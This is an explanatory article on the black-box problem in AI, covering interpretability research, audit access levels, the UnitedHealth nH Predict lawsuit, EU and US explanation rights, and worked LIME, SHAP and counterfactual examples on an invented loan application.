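# The black-box problem in AI and the services that help users assure opaque systems

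## What makes a learned model opaque

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see, but whose inner workings the observer cannot see or does not understand. The phrase goes back to the Second World War, when radar researchers at MIT kept amplifiers and receivers in black-speckled cases. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby later described how a person can study such a device by pressing its buttons, writing down what happens and looking for regularities. The record helps the person predict what the device will do next, but it is not enough to determine how the device works, because many different mechanisms could produce the same record.

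In artificial intelligence, "black box" usually refers to a learned model, a program whose behavior comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Courts, lenders and hospitals use such models to make decisions about people. Because the models are opaque, services have developed around them, including software that explains individual decisions, outside firms that test or audit models, cryptographic proofs, certificates and insurance. How much any of these can do depends on why the model is opaque, and there is more than one reason.

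### A rule on a page and a network of weights

Learning from data does not by itself make a model opaque. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints a complete learned model that uses age, sex and number of prior offenses to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and for anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can see that the model predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two priors, which rule produced that prediction, and that it would change to no arrest on her 24th birthday. The reader can also object to the model, for instance by asking why sex should count at 20 and not at 21.

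A computer found these rules. An algorithm called CORELS searched the possible lists of rules for the one with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is a price on length. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule gets in only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The model is short because its makers asked for a short one.

A neural network treats the same three inputs quite differently. Suppose they feed a layer of 100 units. Each unit multiplies age, sex and priors by three weights of its own, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A last step multiplies the 100 outputs by 100 further weights and adds them into a score:

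score = Σ vⱼ · max(0, aⱼ·age + bⱼ·sex + cⱼ·priors), summed over the 100 units

That makes 400 weights. Training starts them at random values, then repeatedly runs the network on past cases and adjusts every weight in whichever direction reduces the error. No person picks the weights, and nothing in the procedure favors values that stand for something. The effect of age in this model is spread over 100 products. Which of those products count for a given person also depends on sex and priors, since they help determine which units pass on zero. Large language models, which produce text, have many such layers and billions of weights. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of the safety research group Redwood Research compared making one to growing something rather than designing its specific behaviors.

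Each weight might still have a job that a person could describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on four small language models. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A separate language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To check a rule, they kept the weight on only where the rule held. If the rule is right, this should recover the lost performance, while keeping the weight on only where the rule does *not* hold should not. A weight passed if the first test recovered at least three quarters of the loss, the second recovered no more than a quarter, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The result also had to hold on average over ten fresh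 samples of text.

In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model, 0.4 percent of the sampled weights passed, and in a second ordinary model, trained on simple stories, 1.5 percent did. When the researchers scored Pythia's rules on the text they were drawn from, 12 percent seemed to pass, so most of the apparent meanings were coincidences in that text.

The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has units, so each weight serves several unrelated purposes. Some researchers try to prevent this by forcing nearly all the weights to zero during training. In two of these sparse models, 9.6 and 15 percent of the remaining weights passed the test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the source of one of the two models, reports that the part of a sparse network responsible for a given task was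 roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network with equal performance.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call these percentages a lower bound. The rules could refer only to a word and its close neighbors, so a weight with a subtler job counted as a failure. Even a rule that passes describes only *when* a weight matters, not what it computes. The test suggests that reading the weights of ordinary models one at a time, as one reads Rudin's list, explains almost nothing, but it does not prove that the weights are meaningless.

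A model remains hard to understand even after its builders publish its weights. Anyone can download Pythia-70m, run it, alter it and print out all 70 million of its weights. Publication is valuable because it ends the secrecy and gives researchers something to study. But it gives outsiders only what the builders already had, and the builders do not understand the model much better. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that people outside the field are right to be concerned that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". By September 2026, according to Axios, every leading lab had a team trying to figure out what its own AI was doing.

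### Secrecy, lack of skill, and scale

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. First, companies and governments keep systems secret on purpose. Second, most people lack the technical skill to read code or a statistical model. Third, machine learning at a useful scale works in a way that does not match human reasoning, so it remains opaque even to trained readers with full access. A remedy for one source can leave the other two in place.

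COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is opaque because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand from surveys, and it uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of the three-rule list. Rudin concluded from its documentation that it would count as an interpretable model if it were not proprietary.

Secrecy is also common among the companies that build the largest models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found that their average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that they were most opaque about training data, computing power and how people use the finished models. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators and companies that year.

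A model can also be opaque because people lack the skill to read it. Rudin reproduces another model, a five-line points table for the risk of arrest within three years of release. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and the table lists a 73.1 percent risk for two points. The same model can be written as p = 1/(1 + e^(1−s)), where s is the number of points. The two versions are identical to a statistician, but a defendant, and perhaps the defendant's lawyer, can check the table and probably can't check the formula. Disclosing the formula would not help either of them. They need someone to explain it or a model in a form they can read themselves.

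Disclosure and education do not remove the opacity that comes from a model's scale and the way it learns. Rudin describes a neural network for x-rays whose output depended on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of x-ray machine and was not evidence about the patient. Its makers had the data, the weights and the expertise, but they still had to discover this. A deployer can switch to a simpler model if one does the job as well. Otherwise, the deployer can test the model's behavior or try to work out what happens inside it, but these are only partial remedies.

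Ignacio Cofone's Oxford essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (June 2026) divides opacity into nearly the same three kinds. Cofone, a law professor, considers deliberate secrecy the most consequential kind and a policy decision that somebody should have to justify. His main case is a tool that the insurer UnitedHealth used in deciding how long to cover elderly patients' care. He grants that even engineers often cannot say why a deep network gave a particular output, but argues that a system can be hard to explain fully and still be open to scrutiny. An institution can report how many people it approved and refused in each group, and how its errors are distributed, without revealing its code. Independent auditors can read the code under a non-disclosure agreement.

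Institutions often reply that people would game a system they understood. Cofone answers that gaming is possible only if people can change how they score on the criteria, the change is easy, and it doesn't really improve their standing. A borrower who gets a better rating from a credit model by paying bills on time for years, for example, isn't gaming it, because they have become a better risk.

This argument applies quite broadly to scores based on a table of facts about a person. Rudin, who had worked on applications in health care, criminal justice and finance, wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a full black box. If she is right, an institution that buys a black box for such a purpose has usually chosen opacity it did not need. She concedes that interpretable models can take more effort and expertise to build, and that it is hard to see how a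 company would profit from selling a model as simple as the three-rule list.

The argument is weaker for large language models. Nobody has a readable model that does the same work, and the sparse models described above have only some of the ability of ordinary ones. Although an institution cannot choose to understand a language model, it can still choose whether to use one and whether to publish its error rates.

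### Who is asking, and what an assessor may see

The developer builds the model and the deployer uses it in a product or a decision, though one company may do both. The affected person is whoever the decision concerns, and may never deal with the developer. These parties, along with regulators and insurers, need to know different things about an opaque system. A developer wants to know why the model fails on certain inputs and whether a change will fix it. A deployer wants to know whether the model is reliable enough for a particular purpose, and who is responsible for the damage if it is not. The affected person wants to know why the decision was made and whether it was correct. A regulator wants to know whether the company's statements are true and its practices lawful. An insurer wants to know how often the system will fail and at what cost, and needs figures that are comparable between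 companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some insurers exclude AI-related harms because the risks are so poorly characterized. An average error rate is close to what an insurer needs, but it is little use to someone who wants to know why a bank turned her down.

Assurance is the general name for measuring how far a system can be trusted and communicating the result to those who rely on it. An assessor is an outside person or body that does this work, which takes several forms:

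- An explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular output.
- Testing means running the model on chosen inputs and measuring what comes out.
- Verification means checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training.
- An audit is a systematic check of a system, or of the organization behind it, against stated criteria.
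- Certification is a formal declaration by a certifying body that a system or an organization meets a standard.

The confidence an audit deserves depends partly on what the developer let the assessor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What it allows, for example |
|---|---|---|
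| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Standard test sets, attacks written by hand |
| Gray-box | Some internals, such as the probability of each possible output | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | All weights and activations (the values the network computes on the way to an output), and the ability to train the model further | Study of internal mechanisms, further training to bring out dormant abilities |
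| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the model: code, documentation, training data, internal test results, staff | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision during development |

Gray-box access covers a wide range. At the upper end, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the assessor can run any analysis on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights. Outside-the-box access does not belong on the same scale, because an assessor who has every document but cannot query the model cannot test it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead measures the strength of access by how close the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. It also treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because such access at least yields evidence about the specific system.

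Researchers do not yet agree on what white-box access includes. Brundage and colleagues include the training data, while Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. An audit report that mentions only "white-box access" therefore doesn't show whether anyone examined the data. Assessors can also negotiate for more data or computing power, which can sometimes make up for less access, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out.

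## Why opacity matters to users, courts and regulators

A wrong decision from an opaque system is hard to correct because the affected person does not know what to dispute. Suppose a lender turns a woman down because its records list someone else's unpaid debt as hers. If the lender mentions the debt, she can send proof that it isn't hers. If it tells her only that her score was too low, she can still object, but her objection will look the same as one from an applicant whose score was right.

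Deployers have trouble telling whether an output is right for a good reason or by luck. The x-ray network that relied on the word "portable" presumably got many cases right, since hospitals tend to use portable machines on patients too ill to leave their beds. A hospital with that practice would measure a low error rate, but the same network would do worse at a hospital that used portable machines for everybody. The second hospital could not predict this from the first one's error rate.

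A regulator has to check what a company claims about its own system. For example, a lender may truthfully state that sex is not among its model's inputs, while the model in effect reconstructs it from shopping records. To detect this, the regulator has to test the model or look inside it, and the company controls access for both.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

All three problems come up in a US lawsuit over nH Predict, the UnitedHealth tool that was Cofone's main example. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built it to forecast how long patients will need care after a hospital stay. It compares each new patient with a database of about six million others and returns a number of days, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

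Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, hoping to represent patients across the country. They allege that UnitedHealth used an AI forecast in place of a doctor's judgment.

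UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is only "a guide" and does not make coverage decisions, but how closely staff were expected to follow it is in dispute. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* recounts a report by the health news outlet STAT that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the forecast. If that goal applied to each stay, staff could depart from a 20-day forecast by about five hours in either direction.

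The "90 percent error rate" that news reports and social media posts often give for nH Predict is not an error rate for the tool. Potter traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed and that they won about 90 percent of the time. On those numbers, out of 100,000 patients who lost coverage, 200 appealed and 180 won. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800 cases, and patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The alleged success rate isn't very unusual either. In 2023, patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health program for the elderly, appealed about 12 percent of 3.2 million denials, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. But if the complaint is right about how few patients appealed, appeals were a very weak check on nH Predict.

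In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. Both depend on a statement in UnitedHealth's plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that this separates the denial of benefits from the question of whether the insurer's use of AI broke its contract, and that other plaintiffs could make similar claims.

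UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients, but the court refused. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on what the company had to hand over (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how it works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' decisions; the makers' names | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
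| Policies | Policies and training for claims from skilled nursing facilities since January 2017; everything that analyzes or discusses nH Predict | Documents on compliance with accepted medical standards; policies for facilities where it does not use the tool |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and on projected savings | The group's overall value, revenue and profits |
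| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations; names of those who ended coverage for 300 patients | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Records and members of its internal AI Review Board; government investigations of its AI use in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

Elkins was "not persuaded" that the data, rules and source code were relevant to the surviving contract claims. Those claims depend on whether the company kept its promise that doctors would make the decisions, not on whether the model was accurate. The plaintiffs therefore got part of what the previous section called outside-the-box access, but nothing that would let them run the model. They may learn what managers wanted from nH Predict, but not why it produced its forecast for Lokken.

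The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase does not show which denials were wrong, or that the tool caused them. Elkins required documents from before 2019 partly because they could show what changed.

By September 2026, nearly three years after the suit began, the two sides still disagreed on basic questions, and the court had not decided what part nH Predict played in ending Lokken's coverage. In August the plaintiffs defended their theory that patients had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). On September 1 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to disclose their experts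 (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

UnitedHealth's patients had to rely on the wording of a contract, but in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person agreed to it, that person can ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

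It was unclear at first which company EU rules on automated decisions bind when one calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have nobody to ask, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say it did not know how the score was calculated.

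The reasoning matters wherever a person approves a machine's recommendations. According to Potter, a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. The GDPR does not govern US health insurance, but a European company that worked this way would struggle to argue that Article 22 did not apply because a doctor had signed its decisions.

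The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the explanation has to contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked about it, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that indicated very good credit and explained that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was owed a better explanation. The Vienna authorities then declined to enforce the ruling, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had told her nothing more.

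CK went back to court, which appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert listed CK's own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. For CK to check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

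The Court of Justice instead ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. By that standard, Rudin's points table would do better than the equivalent formula. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from giving an explanation. But it might be enough to tell CK the extent to which different data would have changed the result, for instance that two more years at the same address would have given her an acceptable score. If the company really had produced two conflicting assessments, it would have to explain the difference.

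Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could still decide to withhold the formula from CK.

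The Austrian court had asked whether CK must be able to verify that the company's explanation is true. The Court of Justice confirmed her right to see and check the data about her, but it did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, which would have let her check how the company used the data. This is a weakness in the ruling, because unless an authority or a court investigates, she has to rely on the company's account of how it did so, and the company's first explanation contradicted its own assessment.

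### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for those who build and use "high-risk" AI systems. Most of these systems either serve sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, or are part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Many of the duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of those for high-risk systems. As of December 2026, three of the Act's articles deal directly with opacity.

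| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The developer must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and known risks | December 2, 2027 (Annex III); August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it | December 2, 2027 (Annex III); August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
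| 86 | The deployer must explain, to a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects, what part the system played and the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026 (Annex III, except critical infrastructure) |

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards for high-risk systems are late. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, only in October 2026.

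Articles 13 and 14 are meant to help the deployer. Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A tool can meet that requirement on paper, yet staff may have little room to disagree with it if their managers judge them by how closely they follow it.

The GDPR right applies only to decisions that are fully automated or close to it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also helps people affected by decisions in which a human took part, as the unofficial guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

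Article 86 may not be usable yet, despite its date. The amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III of the Act, as the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed parts include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterward. On a literal reading, if a lender uses an existing model to refuse someone credit in December 2026, that person cannot yet rely on Article 86, and may not be able to until the lender significantly changes the model's design or replaces it. The person would still have rights under the GDPR.

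### Refusals of credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders have had to give reasons for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot just say that she did not meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. The reasons must be the principal ones that actually counted against her. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

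This is less than CK can demand. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But it must list a factor that mattered even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The applicant learns where to look for a mistake, but not necessarily what would have changed the outcome.

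The rules make no exception for models that are hard to understand. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, issued a circular stating that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form when it was not the real reason. Both are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw without changing the regulation. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should first check that it still stands. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute, so a lender using a neural network needs a way to work out which inputs counted most even if the circulars are withdrawn.

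### Is accuracy enough?

The laws above assume that people are owed reasons. The philosopher Alex John London challenged a version of that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He was writing about medicine, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood.
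2. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, so an explanation can be convincing and wrong.
3. What justifies using a treatment is therefore careful evidence, ideally from trials, that it helps a given kind of patient.
4. Researchers can gather comparable evidence about an AI system without understanding its inner workings.
5. So if an opaque system has proved more accurate than one that people can understand, insisting on the second would harm patients for the sake of something medicine does not usually require.

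Patients have died because doctors trusted an explanation that was easy to understand. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

The fourth premise is more doubtful. A drug is the same substance years after its trial, but a developer can update a model every month. Even an unchanged model may be used with different patients, equipment or record-keeping, as the x-ray example shows. A trial supports using a model for the task tested, on people like those in the trial. London accepts much of this, and wants hospitals to use systems only for tasks on which researchers have validated them. But without some idea of what a model relies on,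 it is hard to know which changes in its surroundings call for a new trial.

It is also easy to measure the wrong kind of accuracy. A model trained on past nursing home stays learns how long patients stayed, which depended partly on what insurers were willing to pay for. If staff then have to discharge patients close to the forecast date, the forecast will be accurate whether or not the patients were ready to leave. To meet London's standard, an insurer would have to compare how patients fared with and without the tool. Showing that forecasts matched actual stays would not be enough, nor would reporting the share of appeals that patients won.

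Average accuracy doesn't help someone contest a decision. Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 applicants and 95 percent of those refusals are correct. Knowing that figure won't help any applicant find out whether she is among the 50 who were wrongly refused. If the lender counted a debt against her that isn't hers, she needs to know that so she can dispute it. The audits New York City requires for automated hiring tools compare how often different groups get through. They can be very useful to a regulator, but they don't help a rejected candidate find out whether her own rejection was a mistake.

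London's argument is also easier to make in medicine than in lending. A doctor and a patient usually want the same thing, and the patient can decline the treatment. A rejected loan applicant did not choose the lender's model, and the lender may save money by refusing her.

None of these laws requires the kind of knowledge that doctors lacked about aspirin, so the conflict is smaller than it seems. CK is entitled to learn how her data led to her score, which is possible even if nobody can describe what every weight in the model does. A hospital could rely on trials to decide whether to use a diagnostic system and still tell a patient which findings in her scan the system responded to, if it had a trustworthy way to identify them. Accuracy and explanation conflict only when nobody can give the true reasons for the most accurate model's outputs. If Rudin is right, that rarely happens with scores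 like CK's. It may happen more often with medical images, where London's argument is stronger.

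## Explaining a single decision of a scoring model

A lender that scores applicants with a neural network must usually still give refused applicants reasons, but nobody can find those reasons by inspecting the network's weights. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can supply them without anyone having to understand the model. Each method alters an applicant's details, reruns the model and measures how the score changes.

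An invented loan application illustrates all three. Suppose a model scores applicants on income, debt and credit history, and the lender approves anyone with at least 48 points. The lender refuses an applicant who scores 45. To find out why, the lender compares her with a reference applicant, a typical approved customer who scores 50. It makes up applications that combine some of her details with some of the reference applicant's, and runs the model on each.

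| Details taken from her application | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 50 |
| Income | 60 |
| Debt | 35 |
| History | 55 |
| Income and debt | 50 |
| Income and history | 70 |
| Debt and history | 40 |
| All three | 45 |

Her income always raises the score and her debt always lowers it. Her history adds 5 points to the reference applicant's score, but it takes 5 away when the application also contains her income and debt. A model can easily learn a pattern like this. A long record of borrowing may be a good sign in general but a bad one in somebody who earns well and still owes a lot.

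### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighborhood of a single case. LIME describes that neighborhood in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a text or graying out patches of an image.
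2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which shrinks the more the copy differs from the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually a sum with one coefficient for each of a few features, so that it is most accurate on the copies with the most weight.

The coefficients are the explanation. Mathematically, LIME looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

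Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), summed over the copies z

where f is the black box, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, much like the price on length in Rudin's rule list. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original. Whoever runs LIME chooses σ, which determines how near a copy has to be to count.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The model was right on 94 percent of posts it had not seen, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The model's 94 percent accuracy therefore did not show how well it would do elsewhere, as with the x-ray network that used the word "portable".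 A developer can confirm a suspicion like this by retraining the model without those words.

For the loan, suppose σ is so small that only four applications count, her own and the three that differ from it in one detail. A simple sum fits their scores exactly. It starts at 70, adds 5 for income, and subtracts 25 for debt and 5 for history. If σ is instead so large that all eight applications count equally, the best fit adds 3.75 for history, so changing σ alone reverses whether the explanation counts her history for or against her.

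Even a well-chosen simple model may fit badly if the black box is complicated close to the case, though LIME can measure how badly. The features also have to be able to express the reason. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No patch of the picture explains the label, because the model responds to the color of the whole picture. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the coefficients also have some sampling error because the copies are random.

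### SHAP and Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, or Shapley Additive Explanations, a method adapted from game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. SHAP treats the features as the team and the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score as the winnings.

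To calculate the applicant's Shapley values, the lender starts with the reference applicant's details and replaces them with hers one at a time. The lender credits each detail with the resulting change in score. Because that change can depend on the order of replacement, the lender averages it over every possible order.

| Order | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | +10 | −10 | −5 |
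| Income, history, debt | +10 | −25 | +10 |
| Debt, income, history | +15 | −15 | −5 |
| Debt, history, income | +5 | −15 | +5 |
| History, income, debt | +15 | −25 | +5 |
| History, debt, income | +5 | −15 | +5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +10 | −17.5 | +2.5 |

The general formula for feature i out of n features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of features that leaves out i

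Here v(S) is the score when the features in S come from the applicant and the rest from the reference. |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features go in before i. For history, this gives

⅓ (55 − 50) + ⅙ (70 − 60) + ⅙ (40 − 35) + ⅓ (45 − 50) = 2.5

The three values add up to −5, the gap between 45 and 50. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values divide up an output in a way that satisfies three properties: the values add up to the whole, a missing feature gets a value of zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The first property is useful to lenders because it leaves no part of a shortfall unexplained.

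The number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Three features need 8 runs of the model and 20 need more than a million, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of combinations. One such method, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of fit as LIME but with different weights. With three features, the fit has to match the model's scores for the reference applicant and the real one exactly, and it gives the six mixtures in between equal weight, whether they share one feature with the real applicant or two.

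That is why SHAP credits her history with raising her score by 2.5 points, even though she would have scored 50 and got the loan with the reference applicant's history. Both results are correct. Adding her history raised the score in four of the six orders and lowered it in the two where it was added last, after the rest of her application. Only those two orders match her actual situation, but the other four outweigh them in the average.

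### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it with the GDPR in mind, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. To find one, a program starts from the applicant's details x and searches for the nearest details x′ that the model would approve. A common way to do this is to minimize

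distance(x, x′) + λ · (f(x′) − target score)²

and to raise λ until x′ reaches the target. The distance needs a common scale for all features, since otherwise a dollar of income would count as much as a year of credit history.

The table of loan scores contains two counterfactuals. With the reference applicant's history, she would have scored 50, and with the reference applicant's debt, 70. The program returns whichever change it measures as smaller. If it returns the change in history, she learns something SHAP would not have shown her, but she can't act on it because she can't undo years of borrowing. A lender can restrict the program to changes she can make, and it will then suggest paying off debt.

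That is better advice, but it is less useful if she wants to dispute the decision. She might well object to a lender marking her down for a long credit history, and the advice about debt doesn't tell her that it did. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes. If changing only a forbidden feature, such as sex, would have reversed a refusal, that is evidence that the refusal may be unlawful. But a search for the nearest change won't return that counterfactual if a smaller change to something else also reverses the refusal. The number of counterfactuals needed to check every combination of suspect features grows exponentially with the number of features.

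Advice can also go out of date. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant whom a bank turns down because her account balance is too low. By the time she has saved enough, she may be two years older, and she has assumed that the higher balance will still get her approved. Unless the bank has checked that the counterfactual still holds when her other details change, she could follow the advice and be turned down again.

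### From scores to the reasons on a refusal notice

LIME and SHAP are free software, and companies mostly pay for them as part of another product or service. Google added Shapley-based explanations to its cloud platform in 2019, and Amazon added SHAP to its own in 2020. Microsoft followed in 2021 with a dashboard that can generate counterfactuals. Firms such as Arthur and Fiddler, which monitor other companies' models for errors, have also offered feature attributions. FICO and other credit-scoring companies send lenders a few "reason codes" with each score, and each code stands for a stock phrase.

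Fraud detection companies also explain individual scores to the analysts who review suspicious payments. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) describe a screen modeled on such tools, which shows the analyst a risk score, a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons derived from those values. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection to banks.

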